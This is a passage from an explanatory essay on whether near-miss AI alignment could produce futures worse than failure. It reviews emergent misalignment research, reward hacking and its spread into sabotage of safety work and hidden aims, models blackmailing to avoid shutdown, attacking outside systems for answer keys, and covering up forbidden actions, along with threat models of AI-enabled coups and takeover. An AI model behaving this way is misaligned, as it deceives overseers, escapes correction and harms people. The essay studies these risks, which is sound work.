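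OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a model that soon learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage, even though raters were told to give such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the training.

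This was SignFlip on a small scale, and the more carefully the raters followed their instructions, the better the model learned what to produce. It also weakens the argument that an AI trained on a reversed objective would most likely learn nothing, since GPT-2 could already write before it saw any ratings. Such a result doesn't require the unlikely-looking double flip, because reversing the ratings alone would have been enough in a program that computed the penalty separately. However, "maximally bad" here meant only what the raters had been told to mark down, and anyone who had read a page of the output would have noticed the problem. We also can't tell from a single published accident how often such errors occur or how often developers catch them.

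### From bad code to a bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues got malicious behavior out of a model without reversing any sign. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. The flaws were therefore not enough by themselves to cause the malicious behavior, which seems to have depended on what they implied about an assistant that would slip them in unasked.

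Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on correct answers produced no misalignment, while training on wrong answers produced a good deal, and slightly more when the errors were subtle. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

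To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained to give bad advice.

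On this account, a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and some of them are villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens the villain, and the model then answers as a villain would on other subjects too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

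Emergent misalignment bears on the argument that hell takes about as many bits to specify as utopia, so nobody could specify hell by accident. Wang and colleagues also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a score. Scores that favored bad advice were enough, even though a score conveys far less information than a written example. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. If so, human writing has supplied most of the bits, and further training only has to select the character. But a stock villain who robs banks is still far from an AI with the exact opposite of human values, which would want the worst possible world.

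Wang and colleagues also came close to comparing more aligned models with less aligned ones. They repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the helpful-only versions became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. So in these tests, earlier safety training either made no difference or gave some protection when later training went wrong. This is evidence against the rising part of Tomasik's curve, but only mild evidence, because a helpful-only model has learned from human writing and been trained to answer people's requests. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, it is already some way along the curve.

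The damage was also easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced misalignment to 0.5%. A fault like this is dangerous mainly if nobody notices it while the model can still be retrained. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero, so developers who rely on test answers alone could miss the fault.

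### Reversed, distorted or merely erratic?

Emergent misalignment can damage a model's values without reversing all of them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, but the model's score on an honesty test fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%, a far smaller drop than if the model had turned against honesty.

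The researchers then found the direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty and shifted the misaligned model's activity along it. Honesty rose above its original level, to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively. The researchers infer that the fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The model apparently still represented honesty much as before but was less likely to answer honestly. SignFlip is worrying because it also involves an intact understanding of what people value being put to the wrong use. In this experiment, however, the change was partial and affected some values much more than others.

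The 40.7% figure is ambiguous because it could describe a model that is inconsistent or one that is consistently malicious on certain questions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides an AI's errors into bias, a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts, with total error equal to bias squared plus variance. If a malicious answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, a model with a 40.7% chance of being malicious on every question has a squared bias of 0.166 and a variance of 0.241, so about 59% of its error is inconsistency. A model that is always malicious on 40.7% of the questions and never on the others has zero variance, so all of its error is bias. If given great power, the first model would act erratically, while the second would do the same harmful things every time.

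Emergent misalignment seems to involve both inverted and distorted values. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it was broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterward, so the unevenness is partly systematic. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

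These results don't fit the scattered errors of the railway example. Faulty training pulls models toward characters that people have written about, and many of those characters are cruel. The share of near misses that invert values could therefore be well above what random noise would suggest. But the 40.7% rate of malicious chat answers doesn't show whether that share reaches the roughly 39% at which near misses became worse than alien values on average in the railway example. The 39% is a share of separate near misses, each with its own values, whereas the 40.7% describes the answers of a single model that researchers had deliberately trained on bad advice.

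### When a model learns to cheat

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code on purpose, but they often reward cheating by mistake. A coding task might give full marks whenever the tests pass, and a model may find a way to end the program early that the grader counts as a pass. This behavior, called reward hacking, is a natural source of near misses because the reward is almost what the developers wanted.

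In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production runs that they knew could be cheated on. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating at code. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims in about half of its responses. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time when given work on it. Later, ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

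As with insecure code, context made a large difference. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting, it still cheated almost every time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Later experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat but not in runs that never cheated, and inoculation prompts kept it about as low as in models that had never cheated. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents implying that cheating is compatible with being aligned. The model came to state this belief, even in debate and under hostile questioning, but it gained no protection. A model's stated beliefs about right and wrong may therefore be a poor guide to how its values will generalize.

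Models trained to cheat do not always become broadly malicious. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more. Anthropic later trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 production environments known to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, that model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to please.

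These two results suggest that the models' values were displaced rather than inverted. A superintelligence that cared only about its score would have little reason to create miserable minds, and its rise would probably count as failure. The hidden aims and sabotage in the 2025 study are harder to classify, because a model may sabotage safety work out of malice or to protect its opportunities to cheat. The difference is crucial for the diverted share, because sabotage for the sake of a score makes failure more likely, while malice in a sufficiently powerful AI could lead to a worst future.

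Real incidents so far look more like displacement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to several cases in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company blames failures in its own security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but does not describe a wish to hurt anyone. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so an audit that finds no malice is weak evidence that a model has none. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a related concern, that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers.

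### How far alignment training carries over

Partial success would be less worrying if good behavior spread as readily as bad, because an AI that had learned most of what people value would probably get the rest right too. The best evidence that good behavior can spread comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds on a 2025 finding that AI models in fictional dilemmas would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

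The researchers first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (word fragments) brought it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of different material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

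The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

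This complicates Tomasik's curve, which has only the amount of alignment research on its horizontal axis. Two models can score equally well on a test even if one has learned a principle and the other has learned only to pass the test. Someone assessing an intervention therefore has to ask what kind of alignment it adds, since training that improves only the score could leave the AI's values unchanged and lead people to trust it with more power.

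Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that where safety training doesn't reach, a model falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, which includes a great deal of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a partly aligned model behaves well in familiar situations but more like a dangerous fictional AI in unfamiliar ones, where a superintelligence would spend most of its time.

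Good behavior in training also doesn't show which values a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, followed by identical alignment training, and found that the models could still learn different values. That is encouraging for developers who know which values to write down, but a mistaken idea of what makes a mind happy, as in MisconfiguredMinds, could also persist through training in which every example looked right.

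It is still difficult to predict what training will do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully predict how their methods will behave in new settings. They selected those methods because they carried over, and their first attempt barely carried over.

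Comparing that first attempt with emergent misalignment suggests that bad conduct generalizes more easily than good conduct. A few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's conduct almost everywhere, while thousands of examples of good conduct in one type of dilemma may change little outside it. If this held in general, alignment attempts that narrowly failed would tend to produce models with bad characters. However, 120 examples were enough to realign Wang and colleagues' model, which is evidence against this pattern, though they may have been enough because the model had been aligned before. Nobody has shown that so few examples could give a good character to a model that never had one.

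### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares a partly aligned AI with an unaligned one in a setting where either could do something worse than take over. The models answered questions or acted in staged scenarios, and the studies usually reported the percentage of bad answers. To estimate the diverted share, researchers would need to know how often partial alignment leads to an outcome worse than the failure benchmark.

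Researchers could test this on a small scale by training many copies of one pretrained model. The first group of copies would learn an arbitrary goal, such as producing as many of some object as possible. The other groups would receive increasing amounts of alignment training, with realistic faults introduced at random, such as reversed signs, wrong labels, exploitable rewards and missing topics. Each copy would then run a simulated world. The simulator would record the inhabitants' welfare, but the AI would have to infer it from incomplete descriptions. The welfare scale would have to extend well below the score for a world in which everyone dies, or the worst outcomes would be indistinguishable from failure. The first group's typical score would be the benchmark. Dividing the increase in worlds that score below it by the decrease in failures would give a laboratory counterpart of λ.

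The number of trained copies matters more than the number of questions each one answers, because the faults arise in training and a thousand answers from one model are evidence about only that model. Wang and colleagues trained three copies for many of their conditions. To detect a rise in disastrous near misses from 1% to 1.5%, as in the earlier example of the laboratory's technique, researchers would need about 7,700 copies in each group by the usual statistical standards. Training that many frontier models is infeasible, but other researchers have studied emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

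Small models cannot find the exotic outcomes that a superintelligence might, so the experiment should also vary how many plans each AI chooses from, starting with ten, then a thousand, then a million. If partly aligned copies fell below the benchmark increasingly often as the number of plans grew, while copies with arbitrary goals did not, that would be direct evidence of the danger in Tomasik's curve. If both groups stayed above the benchmark, the main evidence for worrying about near misses would be rare accidents like the one in 2019.

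## Who would control an AI that obeys

The near misses described so far begin with a mistake in training. But training could also work, in the narrow sense that the AI does what its operators want. The outcome then depends on the operators. They may be kind, cruel, or kind but wrong about something important, and a technique that makes AI obedient is useful to all of them.

### A dilemma with two catastrophes

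Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with goals its designers did not intend has a strong reason to try.
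3. A misaligned AGI therefore risks a takeover catastrophe.
4. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, whatever those goals are.
5. Those people can then dominate everyone else, and some of them would.
6. An aligned AGI therefore risks a misuse catastrophe.

An AI that nobody can direct is of little use to a would-be dictator because it will not reliably carry out a long plan. Alignment removes the danger of an AI that nobody can control, but it also meets a precondition for using AI to establish a dictatorship.

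Sharadin objects to step 2 that moderate power is usually enough and that seizing more has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far more capable than its opponents, and that the benefits would be large if its goal had no limit in space or time, such as "maximize pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight". The AI could also seek power while pursuing its goal by more direct means. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important way to stay alive, but people look after their health in other ways too.

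Another objection is that an AGI may be a bundle of habits picked up in training, with no single goal to maximize. Those who answer this objection say that such an AGI could probably still plan, and that training selects habits because they are useful, as seeking power often is. They concede that AIs driven by habits or by limited goals might be misaligned and still pose less risk of takeover.

On misuse, step 4 does not specify whom the AI is aligned with. If it serves everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody else for it to exploit, so by definition such alignment does not create a risk of misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out somebody's plan for world domination. Another might be obedient enough to cause a catastrophe on a single order and still be likely to take over later.

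Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment poses a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma. More alignment tends to lower the risk of takeover and raise the risk of misuse. The size of this tradeoff is an empirical question, and it depends partly on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI shares its operators' current goals but may not follow when they change their minds. A dynamically aligned AI adjusts as their goals change, which makes it much more useful for long, complicated plans, including coups.

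### Which techniques make misuse easier

They conclude that some influential techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that the techniques work as intended, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". The table gives their reasoning for four approaches.

| Approach | How it bears on misuse | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, such as human ratings | Makes a model more useful to anyone; further training can overwrite its refusals | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
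| Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity | Can increase dishonesty or power-seeking as well as reduce them | Developers, and anyone who has the model's weights |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people | Lets whoever does the correcting give the AI new goals | Whoever controls the corrections |
| Robustness, or behaving reliably on unusual and hostile inputs | No direct route to misuse; could stop users from talking a model out of its refusals | Nobody directly, though badly chosen goals would also become harder to change |

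The honesty steering in the previous section uses representation engineering, and someone with the same access could use it to steer a model toward dishonesty. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback from another AI instead of from people, and its developers warned that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and that a tiny amount of further training can remove the refusals. They worry at least as much about the developers, who can change a model's goals at will and might be coerced by a government. An AI with goals of its own might resist misuse, and if it were much more capable than people, it would usually succeed. But few customers want an assistant that resists, and much safety research aims at AI that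 lets people correct it.

The weakest part of this argument is its comparison with an AI that nobody has aligned at all. Catastrophic misuse of such an AI would be very hard, but commercial models already follow instructions well enough to be useful to criminals, among others. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much each new technique adds to the existing risk of misuse. A slightly better way of following instructions may add almost nothing, while a method for giving an AI a hidden loyalty that no audit can find may add a great deal.

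The dilemma also doesn't establish which catastrophe is worse. If living under a dictator with an obedient AI is usually better than an AI takeover, a technique that replaces the risk of a takeover with the risk of such a dictatorship still does good.

### Would a takeover by people be worse?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. He posted rough notes in January 2025 as *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* and later revised them for Forethought under the same title. He first compares the average person with the average AI, before any takeover. Evolution favored people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still rewards this. Developers reward AIs for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any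 society watches its members. He therefore expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than people do.

But the relevant AI is one that has taken over, not the average one, and the takeover is evidence about its values. It shows that training failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction. Whether it also shows bad values depends on how often the two faults occur together. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible AIs have good values and that 10 are willing to seize power. If the faults are independent, 8 of those 10 have good values. If only AIs with bad values are willing to seize power, none of them do. Davidson leans toward independence, because an AI may seize power to promote something good. He still thinks that a takeover should make us more pessimistic about the AI's values, especially since we know less about the range of values AIs might have than about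 the range among people.

A person who takes over the world is also far from average. Davidson expects such a person to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). People can be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with alien values would have no reason to be. He also worries that a human ruler would mishandle threats, or technologies that make the world easy to destroy, though a ruler who took an AI's advice might not. But many bad people behave badly to get something, and someone who already has everything has less reason to mistreat others. Overall, he leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

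Several readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong disagreed. One said Davidson's own arguments had left the impression that human takeover is better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because an AI is then both more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values when it does. He expected developers to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Davidson had raised a similar worry, that such training might give an AI drives to make progress minute by minute and avoid unnecessary work, and that an AI with these drives might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. The cheating in Anthropic's coding environments, described in the previous section, is some evidence for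 Hubinger's view.

Another objection was that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals may well cause it. One commenter answered that nobody has yet had enough power to test the claim about people. The commenter argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95% of people if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The reply was that even a tyrant generally wants something from other people, if only their fear, and that a world with survivors can still improve. It is hard to say whether a ruler would want people for company once AIs were funnier, friendlier and more attractive.

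Some argued that a dictator's cruelty would not reach far, because very few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies. Most of the universe might then be pretty good, with conditions getting worse closer to the ruler. Someone else thought this was obviously wrong, because people have ugly opinions about how whole societies should live, and because a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim all the matter within reach. If the optimists are right about distant galaxies, whether this future is good depends on whose welfare one counts. A classical utilitarian would find it good on the whole, but someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, all of whom live close to the ruler, could find it worse than alignment failure.

 

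So if alignment is hard, a human ruler is better on average, and if it is easy, Davidson may be right. But human takeovers can be better on average and still lead to more of the worst futures. Suppose every AI takeover is worth 0, and a human takeover is worth +20 nine times in ten and −50 the tenth time. Human takeovers are then worth +13 on average, yet a tenth of them are worse than failure. Rulers driven by sadism or revenge would fall in that tenth, which is why those motives matter so much for λ. Davidson's claim that AIs would lack such motives is less certain than it seems, because the models with a "toxic persona" in the previous section had picked up villainous characters from human writing.

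The average AI takeover may also be the wrong comparison. Another commenter noted that alignment work makes a difference when it turns a narrow failure into a narrow success. An AI that was nearly aligned is more likely to have kept some human values than one that was far from aligned, so the averted takeover could have been better than a typical one, or worse if those values were distorted.

### Control that never ends

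Past dictatorships have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group or even one person might use AI to seize power, explains how that dependence could end. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build a hard-to-detect secret loyalty into AI systems, or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and such coups could happen even in established democracies.

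Death has also ended the rule of many dictators. Hutchinson points out that advanced AI might remove this limit by making people immortal, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. She is not sure that control would last even then, because new technology has often upset the balance of power and AI will bring a lot of it. Still, a ruler whose AI invents the new technology first would be better placed than any past ruler to stay in power.

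*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a LessWrong essay, takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that a method for pointing an AI at universal flourishing could point it at anything else, so solving alignment leads to a moment when somebody decides the future of the universe. Most people have never thought seriously about what they would want for the distant future, and the author expects that their choices would be worse than annihilation. If we could make an AI carry out limited tasks safely but could not yet ask it for a utopia, the author would rather we did nothing, believing that people would use the AI to build a lasting dystopia.

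That is a direct argument against partial success, but it rests almost entirely on a very low opinion of humanity. The essay proposes keeping an accurate understanding of AI risk from governments and the public, and leaving the decision to a small group of altruists, probably from the same online community. It admits that this group could also be taken over by power-seekers. One commenter replied that the real task is to prevent any single moment of total control, which seems a better conclusion to draw from the essay's premises.

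A merely selfish ruler with a loyal superintelligence would plausibly have little reason to be cruel. Much of the cruelty in history served a purpose, such as extracting labor or frightening rivals, and this ruler would need to do neither. Making everybody else rich would also cost the ruler almost nothing. But none of this protects people from a ruler who enjoys cruelty, and a ruler who is sincerely wrong about what is good might never find out.

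### Flawed values, faithfully carried out

AI could bring about a terrible future even if no tyrant controls it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* distinguishes human misuse of AI and uncontrolled misaligned AI from a third danger, uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. In this third case, the AI has learned what society values and acts on it without further instructions. Society gives little weight to preventing suffering, so the AI does too. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering to new places, copy lives that contain severe chronic pain, or create suffering digital minds as a by-product of other work.

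Agreement about values today offers little reassurance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* notes that a utilitarian and a Christian may work together to reduce poverty, but with far more power, each might want outcomes the other would consider catastrophic. People rarely discover such disagreements while their choices are limited. An AI that could fully carry out either vision would expose these disagreements, possibly too late to negotiate.

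Many of these futures would be disappointing without being worse than failure. A comfortable society that keeps the customs of the 2020s forever is flawed survival on most views. If it also runs on trillions of digital workers who suffer and whom the law treats as tools, it might be a worst future. That depends on whether more workers suffer, or they suffer more, than after a takeover by an AI with alien goals, which might also have created suffering workers.

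λ depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose that, of the ten percentage points the laboratory's technique takes off the chance of takeover, three go to worlds where a small group gains permanent control. If one in twenty such groups would produce something worse than a takeover, the chance of a worst future rises by 0.15 points, which adds 1.5% to λ. If takeovers would be gentle enough that half of these groups would do worse, the same three points add 15%. However, a regime slightly worse than a gentle takeover is nowhere near as bad as the −100 in the earlier calculations, so the break-even shares from those calculations do not apply to it.

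### How priorities had moved by 2026

Concern about these outcomes has grown among people who work on the long-term future. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine areas by how much they would prioritize assigning a highly capable person to each. He reported in a comment on Hutchinson's post that participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, ahead of risks from misaligned power-seeking AI. Governance after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, and biological risks came fifth.

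Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. The wording also matters, because someone deciding where to send one more person will favor areas that few people work on. MacAskill guesses that these communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor into AI safety as into the problem of power concentration. A participant could therefore rank power concentration first while believing that an AI takeover is both more likely and worse.

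Hutchinson attributes the shift partly to alignment looking more promising than it did ten years ago. She also thinks AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. In May 2026 she thought American government was in a worse state than she would have expected. She is wary of reading too much into the shift, because the turmoil on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power more vivid and because a broad coalition finds tyranny more believable than extinction.

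### What to ask about an intervention

An assessor should begin by asking who would gain control if the technique worked, which may not be the laboratory that developed it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described a laboratory that declines to use its best models for safety reasons but fails to protect their weights. Control would then go to someone able and willing to break into a large company, and the commenter expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, a much better group would be in control. The same alignment technique can therefore have a low λ in one laboratory and a high λ in another.

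It also matters whether anyone could take that control away. Corrigibility helps if a court, a legislature or a truly independent board can order a correction, but hurts if only the ruler can. An AI that refused to help with a coup no matter who gave the order would be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if its values were wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether an AI's tendency to preserve its goals could protect against misuse without raising the risk of takeover too much. Until someone knows the answer, requiring several independent parties to approve any change to the AI's goals looks safer than trusting either the AI or one person.

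Finally, a method that can steer a model toward any goal helps every operator equally, so it is as useful to a dictator as to a hospital. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more hope for robustness and for AI control, which tries to keep an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. They also favor outside risk assessments, legal liability and checks on who is buying computing power, since these can reduce the risk of either misalignment or misuse without obviously increasing the other. They want safety evaluations to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the model, as well as by ordinary users.

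This last question also applies to worlds that would have avoided a takeover without the technique. In the laboratory's example, these make up 80% of all worlds, and a technique that helps every operator would help plotters there too. If it leads to a coup worse than failure in just one in 200 of these worlds, the probability of the worst futures rises by 0.4 percentage points, which adds another 4% to λ.

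## Whether developers spend added safety on speed

In the example so far, the laboratory's technique lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points and its developers behave as before. Real developers may respond to a safer model by releasing it sooner, giving it more power or starting on its successor, and each of these brings back some risk. Economists studied two causes of such behavior, limited liability and risk compensation, long before anyone applied them to AI.

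### Gambling with other people's losses

An owner has limited liability if they can lose no more than their own stake when a venture fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare owning a firm financed almost entirely with debt to playing poker on borrowed money. Suppose the firm can choose between a sure gain of 10 and a coin toss that either earns 30 or loses 30. The toss is worth 0 on average to the owner and creditors combined. But if the owner has nothing at stake, they keep the 30 when they win and leave the loss to the creditors, so the toss is worth 15 to them and they prefer it to the sure 10.

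Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who foresee the gamble will protect themselves by paying less for the firm's bonds. The owner then bears the cost, and so has a reason to accept audits and contractual limits. Most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have lent the developer nothing, so they can't charge it more for taking risks or hold it to a contract.

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a catastrophe that destroys their company costs them the same whether it leaves behind a universe of paperclips or one of miserable minds. Suppose design A has a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of failure, while design B has a 92% chance of a good future and an 8% chance of a worst future. If good futures are worth +100, failure 0 and worst futures −100, A is worth 90 and B is worth 84. A developer who gains 100 from a good future and nothing from any catastrophe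 values A at 90 and B at 92, and so builds B. Such a developer will welcome anything that lowers the total chance of catastrophe, however large its diverted share.

This describes investors better than it describes the people who work for them. An engineer who expects to die in a takeover but live through a lasting tyranny has a strong personal reason to care which one happens.

### What drivers did with safer cars

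Risk compensation can occur even when people bear all their own losses. If an activity becomes less dangerous, people may do more of it or take less care. The best-known study, economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), examined American car regulations. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety devices, but Peltzman found that drivers' behavior had offset virtually the whole benefit. The devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians were killed and nonfatal accidents increased.

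Later studies found a much smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) concluded that seat belts saved fewer lives than the government estimated, but found no significant support for compensating behavior. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended those data to 2019. It found that laws letting the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among occupants and, in most of the analyses, no increase among pedestrians and cyclists. When it weighted states by population, it did find signs of an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths after states tightened weaker laws. Peltzman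 told Chicago Booth Review in *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016) that his study was "a primitive piece of work", and that his critics disputed the size of the response rather than the theory.

The offset seems larger in races, where drivers compete on speed. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports their conclusion that safer cars mean more accidents but fewer injuries, so the recklessness cancelled only part of the benefit. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

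AI developers have more in common with racing drivers than with commuters. But a racing driver who takes a corner too fast is the person most likely to die, while a developer who rushes endangers everyone. That is a reason to expect developers to trade more of any added safety for speed than drivers do in the racetrack data.

### When haste outweighs the benefit

Let s be the amount of safety knowledge, a the developers' haste, and r the total risk of catastrophe. Haste depends on s, because developers who feel safer may go faster, so total risk is r(s, a(s)). A little more safety knowledge raises total risk only if

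∂r/∂s + (∂r/∂a) · a′(s) > 0

The first term is the direct benefit, which is negative because knowledge lowers risk when haste stays the same. The second is the harm from extra haste, which is the increase in risk per unit of haste multiplied by the extra haste the new knowledge causes. Compensation is therefore an argument against safety research only if it is large enough to outweigh the direct benefit.

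Suppose a developer deploys one new system a year, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A technique halves the risk per deployment to 10%, and the developer responds by deploying 2.5 systems a year. The annual risk is then 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%, which is higher than the original 20%. The technique lowers the annual risk only if the developer makes fewer than about 2.1 deployments a year.

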